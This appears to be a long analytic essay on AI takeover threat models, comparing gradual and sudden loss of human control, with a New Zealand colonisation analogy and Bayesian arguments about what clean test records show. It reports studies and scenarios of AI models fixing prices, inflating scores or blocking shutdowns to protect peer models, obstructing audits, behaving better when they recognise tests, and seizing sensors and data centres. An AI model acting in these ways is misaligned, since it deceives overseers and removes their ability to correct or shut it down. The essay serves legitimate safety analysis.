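Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a game in which randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list and earned points if they matched. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. The whole group still settled on a single name, and a committed minority that kept using another name could sometimes get everyone to switch to it. AI agents can therefore reach a shared convention and abandon it without a leader. But these agents played many rounds and lost little when they failed to match, whereas a system that turned too early might not get a second try.

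AI agents sometimes cooperate without being told to. In 2026, Andon Labs had several AI models run competing vending machine businesses in a simulation, with instructions to make as much money as they could. Claude Opus 4.6 contacted its competitors and arranged for them to fix prices. This shows that a profit target can lead an agent to look for allies. Members of a cartel, like participants in a revolt, have to trust each other not to back out. But the agents could send each other messages, so the simulation doesn't show that they could have coordinated without communicating.

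Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to defection. They gave models ordinary tasks in which doing the job properly would lead to another model being shut down. Some models protected the other one without being told to, for instance by inflating its performance score or interfering with the shutdown. The rate varied a lot between models and situations, and the researchers had designed the scenarios to elicit this behaviour. The motive is unclear, because a model might be imitating human loyalty from its training data. Systems that defended one another for that reason would still be just as hard to disable one at a time as systems that did so for any other reason.

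None of these experiments made a group of agents choose between staying loyal and joining a revolt whose size they couldn't see. The attack on Hugging Face came somewhat closer, since agents there had to decide whether to join something that many of them recognised as out of bounds. Some joined and others didn't, although nearly all the activity came from one model. Copies of a model evidently don't always make the same choice, even when they can read each other's messages.

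## Whether the slow story has a point of no return of its own

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should plan around the day they lose the ability to change the outcome much, rather than the day AI systems take control. He called this day the point of no return, and it might come years before the takeover. If people will lose that ability in five years, a career plan that takes ten years to have an effect is useless, even if the takeover is twenty years away.

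Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The agents may take years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to stop them. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians won't slow them down, while safety research falls further behind. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but that has made politics so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

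The last two examples could happen in the slow story while every system still does what it is told. Kokotajlo also allowed that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun.

### A point of no return for whom?

In the comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a reviewer, apparently Zack M. Davis, accepted the practical advice but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. Using the example of a falling ball, the reviewer argued that it exists only relative to a set of possible interventions.

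Suppose a 1 kg ball is dropped and accelerates at 9.8 m/s², so that after t seconds its momentum is 9.8t kg·m/s. A net that can hold 19.6 kg·m/s will stop the ball during the first 2 seconds, and a net that can hold 49 kg·m/s will stop it during the first 5. The ball falls the same way in both cases, so the point of no return depends on the net. If the ball is dropped from 100 metres, it lands after about 4.5 seconds, so with the stronger net there is no point of no return before it hits the ground.

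The reviewer also doubted that real influence would ever end at one identifiable point. In the reviewer's view, anyone pessimistic about AI should think that people lost most of their chances long ago, including some when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

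Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this, but thought most readers already knew it. He pointed out that he had defined the point of no return for a "we", a group that still has a little influence, as the moment when it loses most of that influence. Chances that earlier generations missed therefore don't count.

That answers the complaint about the Greeks, but someone still has to choose a cut-off for "mostly". If a group loses a tenth of its remaining influence every year, it has lost half after about seven years and nine-tenths after about 22, and no year stands out as the cut-off. Kokotajlo's answer also means two groups in the same world can have different points of no return. A lone researcher might run out of influence a decade before an alliance of governments does.

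### How Māori lost control of New Zealand

Clarke offers the British colonisation of New Zealand as a precedent for the slow story. In 1769 Māori were the only people living there, and by 1872 the British had a great deal of control over the country's future. Rohin Shah thought the comparison fitted surprisingly well.

Clarke's dates are reasonable. James Cook landed in October 1769, and the last campaign of the New Zealand Wars ended in 1872. But even after that, King Tāwhiao and his Māori followers kept the colonial government out of a large part of the central North Island until the 1880s.

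The musket trade is the earliest candidate for a turning point. In the early decades Māori mostly traded flax, potatoes and pork for muskets, although Clarke describes the British as buying land with guns and tools. Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, got guns early and from about 1818 launched large raids on tribes that had few. By common estimates the Musket Wars killed around 20,000 people. A chief within reach of these raids could no longer stay out of the musket trade without risking the loss of everything. But it was far from too late for Māori as a whole. In 1840 there were roughly 80,000 Māori and about 2,000 Europeans, and most tribes had guns.

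The next candidate is the Treaty of Waitangi, which chiefs began signing in February 1840. Clarke's figure of around 540 signatories agrees with the usual count of somewhat more than 500. All but 39 signed the Māori text, which gave the British Crown *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and promised the chiefs full authority over their lands. The English text gave the Crown sovereignty. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, concluded that the northern chiefs who signed that February had not ceded sovereignty.

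A chief couldn't keep British rule out by refusing to sign, because Britain proclaimed sovereignty over the whole country in May 1840, while its agents were still collecting signatures. Māori acting together could still have kept it out, at least for a while, since a few hundred northern Māori defeated a larger British force at Ōhaeawai in 1845.

The treaty also gave the Crown the first right to buy Māori land, which in practice kept other buyers out and held prices down. Clarke says the British bought over 30% of New Zealand in 1848 for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. This was Kemp's Deed, under which the Crown paid the Ngāi Tahu tribe £2,000 for much of the South Island. Published figures for the area range from about 13.5 million to 20 million acres, or from a fifth to just under a third of the country, so Clarke's percentage is at the top of the range.

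Ngāi Tahu had reason to fear that if they refused to sell, they would lose the land and get no money for it. A year earlier, the Crown had paid a rival tribe, Ngāti Toa, for land that Ngāi Tahu claimed. Only a wider agreement among tribes not to sell would have removed this threat. In 1858 several North Island tribes chose a king, partly to stop land sales, but not every tribe joined them. By then settlers slightly outnumbered Māori.

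The confiscation law came last, after British troops had invaded the Waikato, the centre of the king's support, in July 1863. The New Zealand Settlements Act, passed that December, let the government take land from tribes it considered rebellious, which mostly made legal what the army was already doing. Britain eventually had more than 10,000 soldiers in the country, while Māori fighters had to keep going home to grow food.

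| Candidate turning point | For a single chief | For a united people |
|---|---|---|
| Musket trade, from about 1818 | Too late to stay out safely | Plenty of time |
| Treaty, 1840 | Too late to keep British rule out | Still possible to resist |
| Land purchases, 1840s and 1850s | Refusal might only help a rival seller | Still possible to withhold land, but with less time each year |
| Confiscation law, 1863 | Too late | Probably too late |

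On this reading, many chiefs lost the power to choose for themselves in the 1820s, but a united people might have kept it until the 1850s. That estimate also depends on how much Britain would have spent to win. The united people in the last column never existed. Māori belonged to many independent tribes, some of which had recently been at war, and no chief could decide that they would all act together.

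In the slow story, a state that restricts AI alone falls behind economically and militarily, much like a chief who refuses muskets. Its own point of no return may therefore pass while an international agreement could still work. But the agreement only counts as an available intervention if states have a realistic way to reach it.

Even the losses in New Zealand weren't completely permanent. In the 1990s the Crown apologised to Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu and gave each a settlement worth NZ$170 million, including some land. The settlements made up for a small part of what the two tribes had lost, and they depended on a government willing to negotiate.

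### Whether proxies alone could make the damage permanent

The settlers in New Zealand wanted land and had an army to help them take it. This makes New Zealand a precedent for slowly losing control to people who wanted it, but weaker evidence about whether bad proxies could do lasting damage without an opponent.

Christiano thinks power-seeking is the main way the slow story gets locked in, but he also allows for lesser harms. If proxies only make AI less useful for hard-to-measure work such as improving governments, he considers that a missed opportunity rather than an existential risk in itself. He compares it to the failures of the education system.

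Of the lock-in mechanisms that Clarke lists, dependence is the hardest to square with this view. But people can depend on a technology without depending on its flaws, so those who couldn't live without AI might still be able to retrain it. YouTube's recommendations, for example, once favoured videos that got clicks. The company later gave weight to watch time and survey responses, and nobody had to give up YouTube.

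A flaw becomes permanent only if something keeps people from noticing it or from acting once they do. Power-seeking systems could do both. Human confusion alone could keep people from noticing, especially if every official measure looked good. However, confused people can sometimes recover. Fifty years later, a dissident group might work out what had gone wrong, and they could still fix it if nothing resisted them. Confusion would be permanent by itself only if people lost the ability to work things out or the problem grew faster than their understanding of it.

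Power-seeking can also begin without a plan. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano says the concern applies even if the reasoning is spread across "a whole economy of interacting agents". Suppose ten companies use AI to deal with regulators, and one company's system happens to obstruct audits. That company avoids fines and grows, so the others copy its system. Soon most of the industry obstructs audits, although nobody designed a system to do so and no system reasoned about gaining control. Competition of this kind in the slow story could produce the influence-seeking systems in the sudden one.

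### Why a half-controlled world might not last

Carl Shulman doubted that the slow story could stay slow for long and expected one of two extremes. If people have fairly well aligned AI, he argued, they will immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to reverse problems such as Facebook maximising clicks. If they have lost the power to reverse such problems, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

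Some invented numbers show what this would mean for the point of no return. Suppose whichever side has more than half of the control over society uses it to gain more, so that each side's distance from 50% grows by half every year. If people start with 54%, they have 56% after one year, 59% after two and about 80% after five, but if they start with 46%, they have only about 20% after five.

This process has a point of no return at 50%, even though control changes by only a few percentage points in the first years on either side of it. The cut-off still depends on which interventions are available. A reform that won back 5 points would rescue the people who start with 46%, but a year later it would leave them with only 49% and fail. A reform that won back 10 points would work after two years, but not after three.

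Another commenter, SoerenMind, questioned Shulman's optimistic branch. Somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so the plan would work best if people could check their answers. But if people could do that, supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place.

Shulman could also imagine an intermediate outcome in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan keeps control of its AI assistants and robot army. If the powers were closely enough matched, human-controlled and AI-controlled states might exist side by side, with the point of no return passed in some countries but not others.

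If a robot takeover follows the loss of control by about a year, as Christiano guessed, the slow story has little time to become permanent on its own. It would then matter because it is people's last chance to act.

### How the slow story ends when Christiano retells it

In 2021 Christiano wrote a longer failure story in which AI systems keep trying to produce results that look good to people. He didn't think it especially likely. It assumes that alignment is harder and society handles AI more competently than he expected.

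In this story, AI builds factories, invests money and designs weapons, and people increasingly judge it by results because they can't follow the details. Early on, for example, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an automated factory colludes with its auditors. People respond by penalising any result that later turns out to be false and by adding more sensors and auditors. This works, and people become healthier and richer.

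For a while, people still understand enough to shut everything down, but a country that did this alone would have to accept military irrelevance, so none does. Later, nobody can tell a real warning from a false one, because AI auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem they can't explain, while others always report that everything is fine. When people inspect a factory, they find machines whose purpose they can't work out.

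The story ends with a takeover. AI systems break into the sensors, disrupt communications and seize the data centres, where they replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and the survivors have no power. Experts aren't surprised, and Christiano says there was no sudden event that they could have avoided if they had known about it.

These systems have learned to make the reports look good, and the best way to do that turns out to be controlling the reports permanently, so they don't need a secret ambition from the start. A story about proxies can therefore end as violently as the sudden story, but only when the systems start seizing control.

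The point of no return comes before the seizure. A single country reaches it when stopping would make that country militarily irrelevant. All countries acting together reach it later, perhaps when they no longer understand the machinery well enough to shut it down safely or to know what to repair.

### Orders that come to nothing

Christiano described a quieter ending when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in 2021. He imagined a very rich person who gives subordinates instructions that somehow never lead to anything. The rich person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. This was Christiano's default picture of failure, because he didn't expect people to push back very hard. If they did, he thought the result could be violent conflict or AI systems manipulating them.

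On this view, people may be unable to win a fight even if none ever happens. Christiano imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability, which also ran most of the armies that mattered. People who wanted to take work away from the AI systems would have nobody else to give it to, and the systems could stop them from trying. He compared this to having ten bad employees for every human being. The drift could still be quick, because in the same interview he guessed that AI would take between one and five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete.

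The sudden story's bloodless ending looks much the same. In it, generals find that automated armies ignore their orders. Christiano adds that influence-seeking systems might take over legally, or by manipulation and deception.

The generals find out in a day what the rich person may never find out, although they too may have lost control years earlier.

The two stories also give different reasons why an order might fail. In a badly run bureaucracy, an instruction can get lost even though nobody objects to it, and a determined leader can send someone to find out where it went. Systems that refuse an order will also resist whoever is sent to investigate. Only refusal makes the problem permanent, which supports Christiano's view that power-seeking is the main reason the failure would be permanent.

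In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether AI would need robot armies. She could easily imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion. In that scenario, AI would kill people only as an afterthought, once it was in control and had machines to replace human labor. Everyone might agree to "euthanasia", possibly without understanding what it meant. Any fighting might be mostly between humans.

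Persuasion makes the point of no return harder to define, because people might still have the weapons, workers and legal powers to take back control but not want to. If the point comes only when they would fail even if they understood the situation and tried, they haven't reached it. But they may have passed it long ago if it comes when they can no longer be brought to understand and try. The second definition matters more in practice, because an ability that nobody can be brought to use doesn't protect anyone. Political will can return, though, so one generation's indifference doesn't necessarily settle the matter for the next.

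Wei Dai raised a more extreme possibility, that AI-powered propaganda makes everyone "effectively insane". Christiano classed this as a separate problem from intent alignment. Dai replied that it looked like an extreme case of getting what you can measure, since persuading people is one of Christiano's examples of an easily measured goal. Dai's classification seems better where the propaganda comes from systems that developers trained to persuade. But a well-aligned system could also spread propaganda because its owner wanted it to, and solving intent alignment wouldn't prevent that.

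### How slow erosion could set off a sudden turn

Christiano connected the two stories more closely in his 2023 talk. He too treated general cooperation and general defection as equilibria, and suggested that a cascade could tip the world from one to the other. If a few systems started behaving strangely, a loss of human control would look more likely, and other systems would follow.

He added that cooperation becomes less stable as takeover gets easier. If overpowering people required nearly every AI system, a few rebels would change little, but if a small fraction were enough, a few rebels might show all the others that it was time to rebel.

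In the slow story, the automation of institutions and the loss of human skills make takeover easier, even if no system is trying to bring it about. On this account, the slow story matters even without a point of no return of its own, because it determines how close people are to the recovery threshold in the sudden story and how small a shock could push them over it.

### Whether erosion could be enough

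*Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose control without a coordinated AI takeover. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people.

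Governments are the clearest example. A government funded by income tax has to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content, while one funded mostly by oil can ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if tax revenue comes mainly from AI companies. If AI also replaces police officers and soldiers, the government no longer depends on people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

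Losses in one area then make it harder to resist losses in another. Citizens might vote to limit automation, but companies enriched by AI could lobby against the limits, and AI-written media could make them unpopular. The AI systems in this example don't have to seek power for themselves, because they can serve owners or officials who already have some.

This is the best case for a slow story with its own point of no return, which would come when people had too little bargaining power left to make institutions serve them again. The institutions and their remaining beneficiaries would oppose reform, rather than a group of rebellious AI systems. Christiano's claim about power-seeking would still hold only if it also covered ordinary companies and governments using obedient AI to protect their position.

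A common reply to the paper is that people with aligned AI could ask it how to keep their influence. This resembles Shulman's argument that people would use fairly aligned AI to put things right. Kulveit answered in a 2025 follow-up post that such replies often just move the hard part of the problem elsewhere.

The New Zealand case suggests that he is at least partly right. A wise and loyal adviser in 1820 would have told a chief to buy muskets. That would have been good advice for the chief, but giving it to every chief would have fed the arms race. A wise adviser might also have proposed an alliance, and advisers to several chiefs might have helped them negotiate one. So aligned AI would help much more if people used it to reach agreements with one another than if each used it only to keep up with the others.

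In a February 2025 reply, Zvi Mowshowitz largely accepted the paper's argument. He expected people to hand over power step by step even if developers aligned each AI with its user, but he put "gradual" in quotation marks.

Erosion has a different role in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative account. In her main example, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations make one another worse. People might survive each harm separately, but together they weaken society until a shock that it could once have absorbed, such as a large cyberattack, causes a collapse.

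Kulveit and colleagues think erosion can be a catastrophe by itself, so a society could pass the point of no return while its power stations, shops and hospitals all worked perfectly. Kasirzadeh instead sees erosion as setting up a later collapse, with the critical threshold at the point where society can no longer absorb the next serious shock. This threshold is close to the recovery threshold in the sudden story, except that no AI system needs to turn against people.

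Without such an opponent, it is harder to explain why the collapse would be permanent. Survivors of even a terrible collapse might rebuild over several generations, unless the collapse killed nearly everyone or destroyed something they couldn't replace. Kulveit and colleagues can explain permanence more easily, because in their account the institutions that keep people out of power still work.

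## What good behaviour before the threshold can and cannot show

An influence-seeking system in the sudden story cooperates because defection would fail, while another system might cooperate because it wants what its overseers want. As long as people could still recover from a joint failure, the two systems can have the same record, so an overseer can't tell from the record alone which one she has.

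### How much a clean record is worth

Bayes' rule has the same form as the earlier formula for selection. An overseer multiplies the prior odds that a system is an influence-seeker by the probability that an influence-seeker would produce the evidence, divided by the probability that a straightforward system would produce it.

Suppose influence-seekers and other systems both behave well in 99% of trials before the threshold. A clean trial then multiplies the odds that a system is an influence-seeker by 0.99/0.99, or 1. An overseer who starts out thinking the odds are even should still think so after a thousand trials, however many were clean.

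Now suppose influence-seekers are careless and slip in 10% of trials, while straightforward systems slip in 1%. A clean trial multiplies the odds of influence-seeking by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and twenty independent clean trials multiply them by about 0.15. The overseer who began at 50% should now be at about 13%. If she had begun with odds of nine to one in favour of influence-seeking, they would still be about 1.3 to one.

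This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If all twenty are versions of one test, a system that recognises the first as a test will recognise the rest, and the odds might fall by a factor of only 1.1. A single slip multiplies the odds by ten, which more than cancels the effect of twenty clean trials.

The value of a clean record depends on how much more often influence-seekers slip up than other systems do, and that difference is likely to shrink as influence-seekers become more capable. *What failure looks like* adds that a more complex world gives them more channels for gaining influence, so an overseer can also test the wrong one.

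Some dangerous systems would behave well at first without deceiving anyone. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It is sincerely helpful until it realises that it could achieve this goal by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, so even a perfect lie detector would find no deception before then.

### Why the slow story is easier to observe

A police system that lowers the crime figures by discouraging complaints does so as soon as it finds the method, because it has no reason to wait for people to become weaker. Overseers can watch it working throughout, but they have difficulty judging whether the lower figures reflect any real drop in crime.

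The police figures don't help show whether the system prevented burglaries or suppressed reports, since they would probably fall either way. An independent measurement can help a great deal. Suppose insurance claims for burglary had a 90% chance of falling if there were fewer burglaries, and a 20% chance if people had only stopped reporting them to the police. A fall in claims would then multiply the odds in favour of fewer burglaries by 4.5.

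Zimring's check on New York's figures worked only because the insurers were independent of the police, and this check needs the same kind of independence. That independence may not last, but for much of the slow story people can learn from what they see.

### First critical tries

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the phrase "first critical try" central to this debate. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that people won't get to retry alignment after a sufficiently bad failure, because it would kill everyone. He didn't claim that any of the difficulties of alignment would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

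Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) argues that calling something a first critical try is less informative than it sounds. Drinking from a bottle of water is also a critical try, because finding out that the water was poisoned would be no use to the drinker. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly fine. A first critical try is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely, and people have sometimes got difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, which engineers had practised for in conditions that were similar enough and much less dangerous.

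Whether AI developers can do the same depends on how closely their practice conditions match the real ones. Carlsmith thinks this is the core of the worry, particularly if the systems are working against attempts to discover their motives. He also points out that training might not produce such systems. In that case the step would be safe, even if taking it had been reckless given what people knew.

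He places the critical try at the first point where AI has a decisive strategic advantage, and distinguishes four ways of having one.

| Who could disempower humanity? | How hard is this to avoid, according to Carlsmith? |
|---|---|
| One AI agent, without help from others | Possible to avoid, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough |
| A set of agents that can coordinate | Harder, since people may need some agents to restrain others |
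| A set of agents that all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting their communications isn't enough |
| A set of agents that all seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short period, because people have time to correct each case |

Christiano's recovery threshold corresponds to the third row, and Carlsmith cites Christiano's passage when he discusses it. If two AI agents escape from laboratories in different countries a few days apart, people may have to fight both at once. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have regained full control before the second one.

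Carlsmith adds that there may be no clear-cut first try, because an agent's chance of success is a matter of degree. Successive systems might have a 1% chance, then 10%, then 50%. A system that tried at 10% would usually fail, and people could learn from the attempt, but they would learn nothing from a system that waited.

### Does dividing power among many systems help?

Developers might prevent any single AI from being able to take over alone by using other powerful agents to restrain it, such as AI that defends networks against AI hackers. Carlsmith worries that these agents could then have enough power to take over together. If so, dividing power would move the untested step from one system to the whole collection.

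In the earlier example of 100 equally important systems, people can handle any 34 of them turning but not 35. A developer could test every system separately while the other 99 kept working, and all 100 could pass. But each would have passed when turning was hopeless. To test how the systems behave when turning could succeed, the developer would have to give 35 of them a real chance of winning.

Division can still make the collective case much safer, even though no test has covered it. Suppose each of the 100 systems has a 20% chance of being an influence-seeker. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least 35 are influence-seekers is about one in 3,000. If all 100 run on one model and share its motives, the probability is one in five.

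Real systems would fall between these extremes, and nobody has measured how strongly their motives would be correlated. Carlsmith notes that agents which jointly have enough power may be unable to coordinate, for instance if they can't communicate privately, but he expects coordination to be difficult to prevent among highly superintelligent agents. People could get some protection from tools that aren't agents, or from technology whose properties they can check for themselves.

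### The argument that tests beforehand differ in kind

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide AI development at the point where an AI, or a set of AIs, could kill everyone if it preferred to. People can test alignment methods safely only before that point, but the methods have to work after it.

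In one example, someone wants to make a co-worker called Bob dictator of the country. To find out whether he would abuse his power, they first make him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the job. As the real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which he could not do in the test.

Researchers could test an AI in a laboratory by convincing it that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. Being told that one has a weapon also differs from having built it and understood it in detail. Researchers could instead try to read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how the AI's mind works, which nobody could have tested under the real conditions. The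 theory would be even less reliable if the AI had designed smarter successors with different internals.

They compare this with Newtonian mechanics, which predicted almost everything astronomers saw. There were only small hints that it would fail near the speed of light, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused to approve an interstellar delivery because of that discrepancy would have been right, even though the decision would have seemed absurd.

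Bob's test still has some value, because if he takes bribes as mock dictator, the country learns something important about him before he has real power. It learns rather little if he takes none, just as one slip counts for more than twenty clean trials in the Bayes example.

The argument is much weaker against the slow story. A police system that suppresses complaints would do so in a pilot city as well as nationwide, because fewer complaints improve its score in both cases. Wider deployment may give the system new ways to raise its score, but it doesn't remove a restraint that had made it behave well.

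### The case for intermediate tests

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* is a LessWrong discussion that collects critics' replies to the book. "FOOM" means a sudden, runaway rise in an AI's intelligence. One critic, the philosopher William MacAskill, thinks such large leaps now look unlikely. He pictures people aligning or controlling an AI somewhat below human level, then using it to help align or control a human-level AI, and using both to help with the next. Each generation would give people evidence about its successor and a great deal of AI labour for alignment research.

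MacAskill draws on a distinction Christiano makes. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get the first critical try right, but rejects the further claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

Yudkowsky's defenders say he never made the further claim. In the comments on his 2026 post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one commenter argues that the disagreement must be about how much of what people learn will carry over, which the post doesn't establish. A defender replies that Yudkowsky's question has always been whether people will learn enough, and compares it to asking whether someone who sells paintings will earn enough to pay the rent, which isn't answered by pointing out that selling paintings brings in money.

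In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill asked how anyone can be so confident that present work, if merely insufficient now, will stay insufficient even with help from near-human AI and extra time. A commenter asked in reply how anyone could be confident that it would be enough. Both questions are fair. MacAskill's is a reason to doubt that doom is certain, which is the view he was criticising. The commenter's is a reason not to proceed as though the matter were settled, but MacAskill wasn't proposing that. He thinks takeover risk is high enough to justify many kinds of precaution, including ways to slow down very rapid progress.

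The book's critics and defenders also disagree about whether its argument needs a sudden jump in AI ability. Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk thinks it does. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she objects that the book's fictional AI wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that the argument explicitly doesn't depend on this. But he agrees that a period when AI ability falls between that of ordinary and exceptional humans is a major source of hope, even if it lasts only months or years.

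Mowshowitz is right that the sudden story doesn't require a jump. Going from 34 disloyal systems to 35 is a tiny step, and the thirty-fifth needn't be any cleverer than the others, but it changes whether they would win. The remaining question, raised by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, is whether the crucial problems would show up in weaker models if abilities rose gradually and people looked hard enough.

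In the comments on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, one person argued that earlier models might have been scheming all along and hiding it, so the first model able to take over would test all the previous safety work at once. Another objected that scheming is an assumption. That's true, so this argument can't show that disaster is likely unless training does produce patient schemers.

In the same thread, one commenter compared alignment to car safety, which improves gradually without anyone ever solving it. Another replied by comparing it to the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because a critical seal failed.

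Car safety is a good model for much of the slow story. Gradual deployment reveals bad proxies while the damage is still small, and people can correct them as long as they can recognise what went wrong. In the sudden story, gradual deployment catches careless or impatient systems, but it does little against systems that behave well at every stage because it is still too early to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger for those systems.

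Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy built on intermediate tests. Developers would accept that they may build a misaligned model, and make it a top priority to have tested safeguards that catch and fix the problem. This could work very well against the first group of systems, but against the second it depends on finding signs of misalignment other than bad behaviour.

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every plan, whether it relies on theory or experiment, requires a step into conditions nobody has tested, and that people should make that step much smaller. One way would be to keep manual fallbacks working, so that people could survive more of the failures and learn that they had been wrong. The fallbacks wouldn't make any system more trustworthy.

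### When models recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training models not to break rules covertly. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about principles against deception before acting. Across a wide range of tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. In one experimental run, the rate of such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found causal evidence that this awareness affected behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions when they treated the situation as a test in their reasoning than when they didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

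This greatly affects the Bayes calculation. Suppose an influence-seeker recognises 80% of tests and slips in 1% of those, the same rate as a straightforward system, but still slips in 10% of the others. Its overall slip rate is then 2.8%, and twenty clean trials shift the odds by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 6.7. An overseer would need about 104 clean trials to learn as much as she had expected to from twenty.

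Models can also recognise a test without writing that they have. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month, Anthropic reported that suppressing internal activity associated with recognising tests made misaligned behaviour more common in some cases.

By February 2026 the problem had affected an outside assessment. Apollo ran preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found no flagrant misalignment. But the model mentioned so often that it might be under evaluation that Apollo gave no formal verdict, because it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. An overseer who ignored those remarks would have counted the same tests as evidence of good behaviour.

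A model that behaves better when it recognises a test may have a long-term plan, or it may only have learned from training that test-like situations call for caution. Detecting that something is scoring it can also make a model behave worse, as happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Whatever the reason, if behaviour changes when a model recognises a test, an overseer can't assume that the test results describe its behaviour elsewhere.

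### What visible misbehaviour means in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and the price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulation were both easy to see once people looked, so current models don't reliably wait to misbehave until they would succeed. This supports MacAskill's side of the argument, because developers are still getting the feedback that intermediate tests are supposed to provide.

Visible misbehaviour isn't evidence that every model is impatient, because a patient influence-seeker would be among the models that caused no trouble. Much of the misbehaviour may also be score-chasing, like that of Maxwell's boat, rather than influence-seeking.

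Suppose the misbehaviour stops in a few years, and that of 100 systems, 60 are straightforward, 30 are careless influence-seekers and 10 are patient ones. If developers find and scrap the 30 careless systems, the incidents stop completely, and about 14% of the remaining 70 systems are influence-seekers. If developers instead retrain the 30 but only teach them not to get caught, the incidents also stop completely, but 40% of the 100 systems are influence-seekers.

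How the incidents stopped would be better evidence than the fact that they stopped. Developers might be able to show that particular rewards had caused the behaviour and that changing those rewards removed it, even in situations that models couldn't tell from ordinary work. If the behaviour disappeared from tests that models could recognise but continued for months where nobody was monitoring, the models had probably learned when people were watching.
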